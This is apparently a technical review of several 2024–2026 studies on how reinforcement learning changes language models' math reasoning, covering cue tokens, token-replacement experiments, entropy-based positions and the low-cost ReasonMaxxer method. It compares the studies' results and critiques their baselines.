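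Prefilling is something a user does from outside, so Wang and colleagues also tried to make the base model produce the cue by itself. They changed one matrix in the model's last layer in the direction

ΔW ∝ G C⁻¹

G is the gradient of the cue's log-probability, calculated from ten mathematics prompts. C summarises the layer's usual inputs on ordinary text, and dividing by it limits how much the edit affects the model on such text. The researchers increased the size of the edit until the cue's average probability reached 0.95. Both models then came close to the accuracy they had reached with the cue prefilled. A weight change aimed only at the cue can reproduce much of the gain, though the edited matrix acts at every position and might also make "Okay" more likely later in an answer.

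The effect of a cue comes from earlier training, not from the word's meaning. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in one stage of Olmo's training data. When Wang and colleagues repeated part of that stage with "okay" changed to "chicken" throughout, accuracy with "Chicken" as the cue rose from 2.4% to 37.2%, close to the 38.3% for "Okay" in the same model. RL can therefore raise accuracy a lot by making such a word more likely, without teaching the model the reasoning that follows it.

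### Why the estimates differ

The benchmark explains part of the difference between 35% and nearly 100%. Olmo's cue recovers all of the gain on MATH-500 but only 49% to 60% of it on AIME. Harder problems can't explain all of the difference, though, because Qwen3-14B's cue matches the RL model on AIME too.

The amount of RL training may matter as well. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B on 7,500 problems for 300 steps, with 512 answers per step, each limited to 4,096 tokens. Zhang, Lu and colleagues used more than twice as many problems and trained Qwen3-4B for 460 steps, with 1,024 answers per step. A shorter run on easier problems may improve little beyond the opening of an answer.

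The prompt also has a large effect. Both teams tested Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH-500. With Wang and colleagues' plain-text prompt, it scored 54.9% without a cue and 71.5% with their chosen cue, "To determine". With Zhang, Lu and colleagues' chat-style prompt, it scored 71.1% without a cue. The chat-style prompt may already provide much of what a cue would add, which would leave less for "Alright" to recover.

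The two RL runs shifted this base model's first word in different directions. In Wang and colleagues' run, the probability of starting with "To" rose from 0.20 to 0.58. In the other run, "Alright" replaced "To" as the usual first word. A search might have found a better cue for the base model than "Alright", which was just the second RL model's usual first word.

The two studies also set different length limits, 31,744 tokens in one and 8,192 in the other. A cue that leads to long reasoning could lose accuracy under the shorter limit. The difference probably matters little on MATH-500, since Olmo's cue already helped when Wang and colleagues cut answers off at 1,000 tokens. They didn't report the same check for AIME.

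These differences all overlap, so we can't tell from the papers how much each contributes. Forcing "Alright" on MATH-500 with Zhang, Lu and colleagues' own models and prompt would separate the benchmark's effect from the effects of the other differences.

Cues don't work for every model, either. Wang and colleagues found no effective opening for Llama-3.1-8B, and the cue that worked for Olmo lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already writes out solutions without one.

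### The later replacements

Zhang, Lu and colleagues examined 38 correct RL-REPLACE answers to see what the RL model contributes after the opening. The answers cover 19 problems that the base model had failed on all 16 attempts, and they contain 9,099 replacements that changed the text.

| Type of replacement | Share |
|---|---|
| Ordinary content words | 74.7% |
| Mathematical formatting | 11.8% |
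| First-person pronouns | 4.8% |
| Numbers | 2.2% |
| Opening and pause words, such as "So" → "Wait" | 2.1% |
| Section headers | 2.0% |
| Punctuation | 1.9% |
| The prefix "Re", as in "Re-examining" | 0.5% |

Many of the content words are paraphrases, such as "maybe" for "perhaps". But the category includes every word that doesn't fit the other categories, so it may also contain words that change the argument. The proportions were almost the same for problems the RL model could solve by itself and problems it couldn't, so they are little help in identifying which replacements matter.

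Replacing a single token might be enough to correct an answer. In one AIME 2025 problem, the task is to count the integer pairs that satisfy an equation. The solutions form two families, of 51 and 67 pairs. After the two counts are added to get 118, the base model's greedy token starts a new section header. The RL model's greedy token is "Wait", and the text that follows checks whether the families overlap. The base model supplied most of that check. The families share one pair, so the correct answer is 117. The base model failed this problem in all 16 attempts, while RL-REPLACE solved it in 10.

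The same kind of replacement can also fail to help. In a geometry problem, the RL model's "Wait" leads to a correct doubt about an assumption, but the final answer still relies on it and is wrong.

The appendices list the most common replacements and where they occur, but not how the base model ranked them. We therefore can't tell which positions were reranked and which were shifted, or whether the roughly 250 replacements per answer include a few that the base model would almost never have made. Results from Akgül and colleagues' Qwen3-4B pair suggest that nearly all would be in the base model's top five, but that pair had a different RL model and was tested on easier problems. RL-REPLACE already computes both distributions at every step, so recording the ranks would be easy.

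### Inserting "Wait" by rule

RL-REPLACE answers contain "Wait" 5.74 times on average, and base model answers contain it 0.30 times. To test whether the word itself caused the improvement, Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried several simple insertion rules on the base model. Inserting "Wait" whenever the model began a section header straight after a block of formulas lowered accuracy on AIME from 10.00% to 4.48%. A similar rule for "Re" gave 4.32%, and the two together gave 2.29%. Making "Re" more likely without forcing it gave about 8.5%, a drop within the normal variation between runs.

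Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's top five candidates. Accuracy fell to 6.25%, even though every insertion that changed the greedy choice would count as reranking by the usual cut-off. None of the 282 answers with six or more insertions was correct. Some of those answers were probably failing already, since a model may rank "Wait" highly more often when its answer is going wrong. Still, the result shows that a token's presence in the top five is weak evidence that choosing it will help.

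The timing of a cue matters in the same way. When Wang and colleagues inserted "Okay" at the start of Olmo's first or second paragraph, accuracy on MATH-500 was 69% to 71%. Inserting it at the start of the third, fourth, fifth or sixth paragraph gave 23% to 30%, below the 38% with no insertion.

These rules were crude, so their failure doesn't prove that RL teaches only how to choose the right moment. A more precise test would keep only the "Wait" replacements that the RL model makes and compare them with the same number of "Wait" replacements at other plausible positions. The base model's uncertainty can also help locate positions worth changing, as a later section explains.

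### Solving more problems with many attempts

RL-REPLACE copies the RL model's choices at disagreements but not its greater confidence elsewhere, so its answers vary more than the RL model's. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings (the first 300 characters), RL-REPLACE 9.7 and the RL model 3.2. To see whether this variety helps, Zhang, Lu and colleagues drew 256 answers per problem from RL-REPLACE and 512 each from the base and RL models.

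| Model and method | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@128 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 10.26% | 31.02% | 52.50% | 61.64% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 19.77% | 39.41% | 57.10% | 61.40% |
| Qwen3-4B, RL-REPLACE | 18.98% | 41.69% | 60.96% | 67.50% |
| Qwen3-8B, base | 19.77% | 38.64% | 58.09% | 68.33% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL | 28.32% | 50.10% | 60.64% | 66.82% |
| Qwen3-8B, RL-REPLACE | 27.16% | 51.69% | 64.20% | 72.50% |

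With 256 attempts, the Qwen3-4B base model has caught up with the RL model, but RL-REPLACE scores about 6 points higher than either. The interval for its lead over the RL model is 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain because the interval, −0.3 to 10.7 points, includes zero.

Mixing whole answers from the two models gave a lower pass@256 than RL-REPLACE, which combines the models within each answer. When each attempt came from the RL model with probability 0.92 and from the base model otherwise, pass@1 matched RL-REPLACE's, but pass@256 was only 61.45%. Changing the RL model's temperature to 0.4 or 0.8 lowered its pass@256.

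The comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, but RL-REPLACE runs two models for every token. Its answers are about as long as the RL model's, so 128 attempts take roughly as much compute as 256 from the RL model. At roughly equal compute, RL-REPLACE loses its advantage, scoring 60.96% against the RL model's 61.40% for Qwen3-4B and 64.20% against 66.82% for Qwen3-8B.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues don't conclude that RL creates solutions the base model could never reach, because RL-REPLACE is a hybrid of two models and a limited number of attempts can't reveal everything a model can write. They also haven't shown that the RL model's lower variety causes its lower pass@256. They are similarly careful about eight problems that RL-REPLACE solved within 16 attempts while both other models failed. They chose these problems because RL-REPLACE had solved them, and its accuracy on them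 fell from 9.4% with 16 attempts to 3.6% with 256.

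## Correcting a small base model with tokens from a larger one

RL-REPLACE and cross-sampling take their tokens from the RL version of the base model. When a few of those tokens recover most of the gain, the base model may already have had the ability and needed help in only a few places. We can test whether the recovery supports that conclusion by taking tokens from a model that is stronger for another reason, such as its size. If a few of its tokens also recover much of its advantage, recovery alone can't show where the ability came from.

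*Reasoning Can Be Restored by Correcting a Few Decision Tokens* (Shen, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that works as such a test, although the paper interprets it differently. The main base model is Qwen3-0.6B-Base. The tokens come from a guide, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model in thinking mode, which reasons at length before answering. The guide has about thirteen times as many parameters as the base model and isn't a later version of it.

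### The disagreement score and the takeover

At each position, a program computes the cross-entropy between the two models' next-token distributions:

s = −Σ p_B(v) log p_G(v) = H(p_B) + KL(p_B‖p_G)

Here p_B and p_G are the probabilities under the base model and the guide, and H is the base model's entropy. The score is high where the base model favours tokens to which the guide gives little probability, but also where the base model is uncertain. If the RL model in the opening example were the guide, the score after "so x = 4." would be 1.64, of which 1.37 is the base model's entropy and would remain even if the guide were identical to the base model.

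The procedure has three steps:

1. The base model answers 500 training problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The program finds the threshold that the top 3% or 5% of scores exceed. It also computes λ, the average score above the threshold divided by the average of all scores.
2. During the test, the guide takes over if the score exceeds both the threshold and λ times the average over the previous 64 positions.
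3. The guide samples one token, and the base model then continues.

On GSM8K with the 3% setting, the threshold is 0.47 and λ is about 3.1, so the example position would trigger a takeover if the average over the previous 64 positions was below about 0.53.

### Where the two models disagree

Shen and colleagues first measured the disagreement score along answers that the base model wrote alone, on six mathematics tests. A few positions accounted for most of the total. The average Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every position has the same score and close to 1 if a single position has all of it, was 0.936. It would be the same if 6.4% of the positions shared the total equally and the rest scored 0. The highest-scoring 1% of positions were most common about 5% of the way through an answer, and by 20% they were hardly more common than expected by chance.

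Both results may partly reflect how the base model fails. In one of the paper's examples, the base model's answer ends by repeating the same wrong solution in a loop. A long loop adds many easily predicted positions with scores near zero. That raises the Gini coefficient and pushes the high scores towards the start of the answer.

The high-scoring positions also overlap heavily with those where the base model's entropy is highest. Some of this overlap occurs because the score includes the entropy.

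To see what kind of token appears at these positions, Shen and colleagues counted tokens from two lists and ignored all others. One list contains planning words, such as "first", "so", "but", "let" and "wait", and the other contains execution tokens, such as numbers, operators, brackets and single-letter variables. Planning words made up 1.9% of the listed tokens in the base model's answers but 14.1% at the highest-scoring positions, about 7.5 times as much. Among the tokens that the guide later supplied, the share was 33.3%, or 17.6 times the share in the base model's answers.

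The larger ratio compares tokens from two different models, so it also reflects the guide's tendency to write words like "wait". Two-thirds of the guide's listed tokens were execution tokens, so the guide also supplied many numbers and symbols.

### How much of the guide's accuracy comes back

The next table gives averages over the six tests, with eight answers per problem. Alone, the Qwen guide has an accuracy of 78.1% and a pass@8 of 87.3%, and the Llama guide has 64.8% and 81.4%. The last two columns, calculated from these figures, show how much of the gap between the base model and its guide the mixture closes.

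| Base model | Tokens from the guide | Accuracy | Pass@8 | Accuracy gap closed | Pass@8 gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | None | 13.0% | 36.0% | – | – |
| Qwen3-0.6B | About 4% | 29.1% | 61.4% | 25% | 50% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | About 13% | 52.4% | 80.0% | 61% | 86% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | None | 30.8% | 51.8% | – | – |
| Qwen3-1.7B | About 6% | 43.6% | 73.5% | 27% | 61% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | About 16% | 62.1% | 83.8% | 66% | 90% |
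| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 4.6% | 21.2% | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 3% | 12.0% | 33.8% | 12% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 12% | 38.0% | 67.9% | 55% | 78% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | About 20% | 55.4% | 76.1% | 84% | 91% |

The paper reports recovery of 91% and 157% for Qwen3-0.6B when the mixture is compared with the thinking version of the same 0.6B model, which has a pass@8 of 64.1%. Recovery is only 50% and 86% when the mixture is compared with the guide. Accuracy recovers more slowly than pass@8.

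As controls, Shen and colleagues had the guide write either a random 25% of the tokens or an opening block a quarter as long as the guide's own answer. Accuracy was 26.4% with random positions and 25.7% with the opening block, both below the 29.1% reached when the guide wrote only 4% of the tokens at selected positions. Pass@8 was also lower in both controls.

Qwen3-0.6B still needed the guide after the opening block, whereas Olmo-3-7B did as well as its RL model on MATH-500 once the RL model had written the opening. The models and tests differ, but we would expect this contrast if the larger guide was supplying something the base model couldn't continue on its own.

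Choosing the positions by the base model's entropy works better than choosing them by the cross-entropy score. When the guide supplied the token wherever that entropy was unusually high, it contributed 8% of the tokens. Accuracy was 65.8%, and pass@8 was 87.2%, almost the same as the guide's own.

The Llama guide is the same size as its base model. DeepSeek made it by training Llama-3.1-8B to imitate answers from the much larger DeepSeek-R1. When about 12% of tokens come from this guide, the mixture closes 78% of the pass@8 gap. Qwen3-0.6B closes 86% with 13% of tokens from a guide thirteen times its size. We therefore can't infer from high recovery whether a guide was trained from the base model.

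### How the small model ranks the guide's tokens

Shen and colleagues don't give the base ranks of the guide's tokens, so we can't tell how many takeovers happened at reranked positions and how many at shifted ones. In *Select to Think*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report ranks for other pairs of small and large models, all already trained to follow instructions. The figures below cover the 1% of positions with the highest KL divergence on MATH-500.

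| Small model and guide | Guide's top token is the small model's first choice | Guide's top token is in the small model's top 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 32B | 32.9% | 96.3% |
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 23.3% | 92.2% |
| Phi-3, 3.8B and 14B | 31.4% | 97.5% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | 9.9% | 84.8% |

Even where the two models differ most, the larger model's top token is usually among the smaller model's top candidates. At random positions, the 32B Qwen model's top token was the 1.5B model's first choice 93.4% of the time and in its top eight 100% of the time, to the nearest tenth of a percent.

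Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, found similar agreement between a 1.5B and a 32B model, both trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. On mathematical text written by the 32B model, the 1.5B model's next token differed at 6.8% of positions. Another model classified the difference as a change in reasoning, rather than in wording (such as "let us" for "let's"), at only 2.8% of all positions.

These figures partly provide the baseline that Akgül and colleagues' study lacks. Two models of very different sizes from related families agree at about 93% of positions, not far below the 96% to 99% for a base model and its RL version. Where they disagree, the larger model's choice is nearly always among the smaller model's likely candidates, as it is with RL. The comparison is rough because the cut-offs and texts differ. Still, a low disagreement rate and choices from among likely candidates are clearly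 not unique to RL.

### What a few familiar tokens can carry

Ye and colleagues then restricted the 32B model to choosing from eight candidate tokens generated by the 1.5B model at the 1% of positions with the highest divergence. Average accuracy on four mathematics tests rose from 36.9% to 55.8%, compared with 55.7% when the 32B model could choose any token at such positions.

Ye and colleagues conclude that small models have the knowledge but fail to select the right candidate. Knowledge and selection are hard to separate, because a language model's knowledge is expressed in how it ranks tokens. A student doesn't know the answer to a question if they can only narrow it down to four options.

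The problem is easy to see on multiple-choice tests such as ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that usually have four options. The 0.5B model's accuracy rose from 29.9% to 77.1% when the 32B model chose among its candidates. All four answer letters are probably among the small model's top eight tokens when it answers, so the 32B model could supply the correct answer just by picking a letter. When Ye and colleagues trained the small model to choose for itself, using only mathematics problems, it reached 42.5%.

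An answer in the AIME, a math competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so ten choices between two candidates are enough to specify it. A guide that supplies 4% of the tokens in a 3,000-token response makes 120 choices. Nothing suggests that the guide spells out answers in this way, but it could pass on a lot of information even at a low replacement rate.

Shen and colleagues' results suggest that some of the improvement comes from the larger model's own abilities. With 13% of its tokens from the 8B guide, Qwen3-0.6B scored 52.4%, while the thinking version of the same small model scored 43.4%. The simpler explanation is that the 8B model supplied the difference, though better training might have drawn more out of a 0.6B model. On 50 graduate-level science questions, the base model scored 22.5% alone, which is close to chance with four options, and 37.1% with 5% of its tokens from the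 guide.

The same limit applies when the guide is the base model's own RL version. RL-REPLACE's high recovery rate doesn't show that the base model could have made the RL model's choices by itself. The training procedure gives a separate reason to think that an RL model's choices draw on what the base model had already learned, since it rewarded the model's own answers and provided no others to copy. The recovery rate adds little to that argument.

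The amount of help needed might still be informative. RL-REPLACE closed 90.5% of its accuracy gap with 4% of the tokens, while a similar share closed only 25% of the gap between Qwen3-0.6B and its guide. However, the first gap was about 9 points and the second about 65, so the larger guide's tokens raised accuracy by 16 points, compared with 8 for RL-REPLACE. A fair comparison would use gaps of similar size and the same rule for choosing positions.

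### What the base model contributes

Shen and colleagues favour the view that base models already have much of the ability to reason and that later training mainly activates it. They argue that the small model fails because it chooses the wrong next step, not because it can't carry out the steps. In their example of a word problem about a football match, the base model alone misreads an ambiguous clause and gets stuck in a loop. In the mixed answer, the guide's "Wait" starts a check of the wording, and the base model does most of the arithmetic.

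The base model writes 87% to 96% of the text in the Qwen3-0.6B experiments. When the guide supplied 13% of the tokens, 152 of 400 problems went from no correct answer in eight attempts to at least one, and only 3 went the other way. A model that couldn't carry out the steps would gain little from better decisions. But Shen and colleagues describe the guide as a "controller" that keeps the solution on track. If the base model can't do that itself, it lacks an important part of the ability to solve the problem.

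How well the small model can use a token also matters. *FutureBridge* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intervened at an average of only 4.8 positions per problem, using candidates from Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-32B. A trained selector picked the candidate that would best help the small model continue towards a correct solution. Average accuracy on five mathematics tests rose from 37.3% to 50.4%. Picking the candidate that the 32B model ranked highest gave 47.2%, so the stronger model's top choice isn't always the most useful one for the weaker model. Limiting the selector to the small model's own top eight tokens gave 47.9%, which suggests that most, but not all, of the useful tokens were already among those eight.

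Evidence that an ability lies in the base model is stronger if the guiding model fails at the task alone. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) used a small instruction-trained model to guide a much larger base model. The small model supplied the next word whenever the base model's top token had a probability below a threshold of 0.3 or 0.4. It typically wrote about 10% of the text, mostly formatting and phrases such as "let's".

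One test by Fei and colleagues asks for the last letters of several words, joined together. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 base model scored 6.7% alone, and its 2-billion-parameter guide scored 4.7%. Together they scored 86.0%, above the 82.0% of the large model's instruction-trained version. The guide can't have supplied an ability it barely showed by itself. Fei and colleagues also found that a larger guide added little, while a larger base model added a lot.

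This is good evidence that the base model could already do the task and mainly needed help to start answering in a suitable way. It is much weaker evidence about competition mathematics, where the guide in Shen and colleagues' experiment can solve most of the problems alone.

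## Predicting the positions and learning the choices without an RL-trained model

All the replacement experiments so far needed a second model running beside the base model. Doing without the second model requires finding both the positions where a different choice would help and the right choice at each. The base model's uncertainty helps a great deal in finding the positions, though partly for a reason that has little to do with reinforcement learning.

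### Where the base model hesitates

The idea goes back to *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025), in which Wang, Yu and colleagues computed the entropy at more than a million positions in answers to competition problems by Qwen3-8B, a fully trained reasoning model. About half the positions had an entropy below 0.01, and 20% exceeded 0.672. The paper calls the tokens with the highest average entropy forking tokens, because the solution can branch there. They include "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and pieces of formulas had the lowest averages.

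They then trained Qwen3-14B-Base with DAPO and compared the most uncertain 20% of positions before and after training. The two sets overlapped by 86.67%, compared with 20% expected by chance, so the RL model is uncertain at mostly the same positions as its base model. This overlap doesn't show where the preferred token changes, because a model can stay uncertain at a position and still swap its two most likely tokens.

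In a more direct experiment, they ran DAPO again but updated the model only on the most uncertain 20% of tokens in each batch. Average accuracy on six mathematics tests was 54.2% for the 8B model, against 53.7% with all tokens. The gap was larger for the 14B model (64.4% against 61.4%) and the 32B model (70.7% against 66.6%). Training the 8B model on only the other 80% worked much worse. Part of this follows from the softmax arithmetic at the start. A token with a probability near 1 gets almost no update anyway, so leaving it out makes little difference.

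Akgül and colleagues looked at the positions where a finished RL model differs from its base model. The base model's average entropy at reranked positions was 7.58 times its average at unchanged positions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 8.27 and 9.41 times for the GRPO and PPO versions of Qwen2.5-7B, and 12.63 times for Qwen3-4B.

Zhang, Lu and colleagues measured how well entropy picks out individual positions, which a ratio of averages doesn't show. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen target position scores higher than a randomly chosen other position. Random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect predictor gets 1. Their targets were the 10% of positions with the highest KL divergence between the two models, in AIME answers written by Qwen3-4B-Base. Entropy alone scored 0.945 on the 2024 problems and 0.960 on the 2025 ones. A classifier using six features of the base model's output scored 0.969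 and 0.980, but training it required labels from an RL model.

Even that classifier raises many false alarms. To catch 90% of the targets, it has to flag about one position in six or seven, and only 54% to 62% of the flagged positions are targets.

The result also depends heavily on what counts as a target. When the researchers targeted the 10% of positions where training had lowered the written token's log-probability most relative to the rest, the best single feature scored only 0.63. They consider this label noisy because training raised the log-probability of most tokens. But it is close to the rule that Huang, Meng and colleagues used to choose replacements, which needed fewer replacements than rules based on entropy or KL divergence. Entropy predicts where the distribution moves a lot, but is much worse at predicting which of the base model's written tokens the RL model would reject.

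(A third label gave 0.993, but Zhang, Lu and colleagues disregard it because it counted unlikely samples as targets almost automatically.)

Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports the strongest correlation. Verma had Qwen3-14B write 64 greedy tokens for each of 32 mathematics prompts, then measured how far RL had moved the log-probability of each of the 2,048 tokens. The rank correlation between that movement and the base model's entropy was 0.95. The more uncertain half of the tokens accounted for 99.8% of the total movement, and the top 5% for about half. Verma warns that the test covers only mathematics and that a correlation doesn't show the uncertain tokens cause the gain. The test also covers only the first 64 tokens of each answer, and the base and RL-trained models tend to differ most near the start.

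### Why almost any small change would look like this

Some of this correlation follows from arithmetic. The second candidate overtakes the first only if its score rises, relative to the first's, by more than the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The table shows the effect of the same 0.5 increase in the second candidate's score at two invented positions.

| | Near-tie | One dominant candidate |
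|---|---|---|
| First and second candidates before | 0.34 and 0.33 | 0.98 and 0.01 |
| Score increase needed to swap them | 0.03 | 4.58 |
| First and second candidates after | 0.28 and 0.45 | 0.97 and 0.02 |
| KL divergence | 0.030 | 0.002 |
| Fall in the first candidate's log-probability | 0.194 | 0.006 |

The change swaps the candidates in the near-tie, while the other position appears unchanged. The dominant candidate there would still rank first after a change nine times as large. All three measures that the studies use (the greedy token, the KL divergence and the movement in log-probability) show a larger effect at the uncertain position, although the scores changed by the same amount at both.

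So even an update that changed scores at random would appear to target the positions where the base model is uncertain. A correlation of 0.95 isn't evidence of targeting until we know what correlation a random update would produce. To find out, we could add random noise of a suitable size to the base model's scores and repeat the measurements, which would take little compute.

In *Sparse but Critical*, the positions that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) changed most, without using rewards, were concentrated more strongly where the base model was uncertain than the positions that DAPO, an RL method, changed most. Some of this difference may come from the text, since the SFT model's answers are less familiar to the base model. Still, concentrating changes at uncertain positions is clearly not unique to RL.

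DAPO's changes at confident positions are more informative than those at uncertain positions, because small score changes can't produce them. This is consistent with the comparison of the two clipping limits, in which the base model had been confident at more of the high-divergence positions under the higher limit. The same study also found uncertain positions that training barely changed. An entropy threshold therefore selects some positions that training barely changes and misses others that it changes substantially, and it misses more of the changes when training is less constrained.

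### Letting entropy choose the positions

Akgül and colleagues tested how much these misses matter. The base model generated text greedily, except that the RL model supplied the token wherever the base model's entropy exceeded 1.2. This version could fail, unlike their full replacement.

It matched the RL model's accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and came close for the same model with PPO. For the other two pairs, it was substantially more accurate than the base model but less accurate than the RL model. It acted on 1.2% to 8.3% of tokens.

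An entropy threshold of 1.2 is strict. Two equally likely candidates give an entropy of 0.69 and three give 1.10, so the rule applies only where the base model spreads its probability more widely than an even three-way split. This makes the match for the 7B model more impressive, and it may be one reason the other pairs fell short.

Akgül and colleagues call entropy a "fully teacher-free proxy" for these positions, but the RL model still supplied every replacement token. Knowing the position is much less useful without knowing the token. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tried using power sampling to have the base model rewrite only the places where their classifier predicted a large change. On the 120 AIME problems, pass@1 was 9.84%, against 10.00% for ordinary sampling, and pass@16 fell from 30.00% to 24.17%. Statistics from their predictor also guided the rules for inserting "Wait" and "Re", and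 those rules lowered accuracy.

### How ReasonMaxxer learns the choices

Akgül and colleagues' answer to the second problem is a training method called ReasonMaxxer. It learns which choices to prefer from the base model's own successes and failures:

1. The base model writes 20 answers to each of 150 mathematics problems, at a temperature of 0.6. A checker marks each answer right or wrong.
2. The method keeps 50 problems that the base model sometimes solves and sometimes doesn't, which gives 1,000 answers.
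3. A program computes the base model's entropy at every position in those answers. Positions above a threshold τ become "decision points", usually a few percent of the text. The researchers try thresholds from 1.2 to 1.8 and keep the one that works best on held-out problems.
4. Each answer gets an advantage by the same formula as in GRPO. The method caps advantages at 2.5 in either direction. A lone success among 20 answers, which would otherwise get 4.36, gets 2.5.
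5. Training raises the probability of the written tokens at decision points in right answers and lowers it in wrong ones. Everywhere else, a penalty holds the model to the base model's distribution.

With D for the set of decision points and A for the answer's advantage, the loss is

L = −Σ_{t in D} A · log p_θ(x_t | x_<t) + 0.2 · Σ_{t not in D} KL( p_B ‖ p_θ )

where p_θ is the model in training and each sum is averaged over its positions.

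At the position after "so x = 4.", the base model's entropy is 1.37. With τ at 1.2, training would make "Wait" more likely there if it appeared in a right answer. With τ at 1.4, the penalty would keep the whole distribution unchanged. The penalty always applies to two-way ties, so the method discourages the swaps that need the smallest change in scores.

Training keeps the base model's parameters fixed and adjusts only a low-rank adapter (LoRA), a small addition to some of the model's weight matrices. For each of these matrices, LoRA trains two thin matrices and adds their product, instead of training a full matrix of changes. For a 2,000 by 2,000 matrix, the full change would have 4 million entries, while a rank-32 adapter has 128,000. ReasonMaxxer uses rank 32 on the four matrices in each attention layer. One pass through the 1,000 answers takes about 125 updates.

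### Results and costs

The next table compares ReasonMaxxer with the RL model that had the best average for each base model. Averages cover six mathematics tests.

| Base model | Base average | Best RL model, average | ReasonMaxxer, average | MATH-500, RL / ReasonMaxxer | Cost, RL / ReasonMaxxer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 18.2% | SimpleRL-Zoo, 28.7% | 28.2% | 49.6% / 50.2% | $200 / $4 |
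| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 48.5% | 47.2% | 73.2% / 70.6% | $6,300 / $5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 22.9% | SimpleRL-Zoo, 46.1% | 46.3% | 70.6% / 67.4% | $600 / $5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 35.3% | Open-Reasoner-Zero, 43.6% | 44.0% | 64.6% / 63.6% | $103,000 / $25 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | SimpleRL-Zoo, 5.5% | 8.9% | 21.2% / 31.7% | $600 / $8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B | 31.9% | STILL-3, 35.6% | 40.1% | 53.6% / 66.2% | $2,268 / $4 |
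| Qwen3-0.6B | 18.9% | GRPO, 20.0% | 27.8% | 37.2% / 47.0% | $100 / $4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.2% | General-Reasoner, 40.6% | 47.6% | 74.6% / 66.0% | $4,600 / $4 |

ReasonMaxxer has a lower average than the RL models for the first two base models and a lower MATH-500 score for four of the eight, although Akgül and colleagues write that it does as well or better "in every case". Some of these gaps could be due to chance, since a single answer to each of 500 problems leaves a standard error of about 2 points, but the 8.6-point gap for Qwen3-4B is too large for that. On Qwen2.5-7B, ReasonMaxxer scores lower than Open-Reasoner-Zero on five of the six tests, by at most about 4 points.

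ReasonMaxxer costs less, but the size of the saving is uncertain because Akgül and colleagues measured their own costs and estimated many of the others from published training scripts. By these figures, SimpleRL-Zoo cost 50 to 230 times as much as ReasonMaxxer, and Open-Reasoner-Zero cost 300 to 4,100 times as much.

They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on right answers alone. This raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 29.8% to 39.8%, about half the gain from the full method, which also uses wrong answers and reached 50.2%.

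Accuracy varied little as the entropy threshold τ went from 1.0 to 2.2, so the exact value isn't critical. But the ablations don't show whether choosing uncertain positions matters at all. A run with no threshold, or with the same number of randomly chosen positions, would test that.

### Doubts about the baselines

A claim to match RL is reliable only if the RL scores it uses are accurate, and several of these scores look far too low. Other teams have tested some of the same models.

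| Model and test | Akgül and colleagues | Another team |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B base, AIME 2024 | 1.7% | 8.2% (*Sparse but Critical*) |
| Qwen2.5-32B with SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 25.5% (*Sparse but Critical*) |
| Qwen2.5-32B with Open-Reasoner-Zero, AIME 2024 | 6.7% | 46.2% (Huang, Meng and colleagues) |
| Qwen3-4B base, MATH-500 | 51.4% | 71.1% (Zhang, Lu and colleagues) |

ReasonMaxxer scored 11.7% on AIME 2024 with the 32B model, well above 6.7% but far below 46.2%. It might score higher under the other teams' conditions, so the true gap is unknown, but the table doesn't show that a $25 method matches a $103,000 one.

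The prompt is a likely cause. Akgül and colleagues gave every model in a family the same prompt. ReasonMaxxer had trained on answers to that prompt, while the RL models had trained with prompts that other teams chose. Limits on answer length may also matter.

Without any ReasonMaxxer training, the Qwen3-4B base model scored 71.1% with Zhang, Lu and colleagues' chat-style prompt, higher than the 66.0% it scored with the plain prompt after training. In the cue experiments, starting the answer with "To determine" had a similar effect. Some of what this model learns from ReasonMaxxer may therefore be a way of answering that a better prompt can produce without training.

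The scores also look odd within the study. Open-Reasoner-Zero does worse on MATH-500 at 32B (64.6%) than at 7B (73.2%). The base Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 29.8% on MATH-500 in the main results and 23.3% in an appendix. General-Reasoner gets 74.6% on MATH-500 but only 5.0% on AMC 2023, another school competition, where its base model gets 21.6%. General-Reasoner averages 59.2% and ReasonMaxxer 57.2% if we leave out AMC and AIME, where General-Reasoner fell below its base model.

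The gains over the base models still hold, because Akgül and colleagues measured the models before and after training under the same conditions. ReasonMaxxer reliably improves these models for a few dollars. It is still unclear how close it comes to well-tested RL models.

### Little reinforcement learning or none

Akgül and colleagues describe ReasonMaxxer as free of RL. Its ingredients suggest otherwise: the model samples answers, a checker rewards them, and training makes the choices in better-than-average answers more likely. The first update shows how close the two are. At that moment the adapter has no effect, so the model in training is still the base model. The KL penalty is at its minimum and exerts no pull. Clipping has no effect on GRPO's first update either. Both methods then push the written tokens at decision points in the same direction,

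A · ∇ log p_θ(x_t | x_<t)

apart from scaling. (∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises the quantity fastest.) This is the standard policy-gradient update of reinforcement learning, limited to uncertain tokens as in Wang, Yu and colleagues' experiment.

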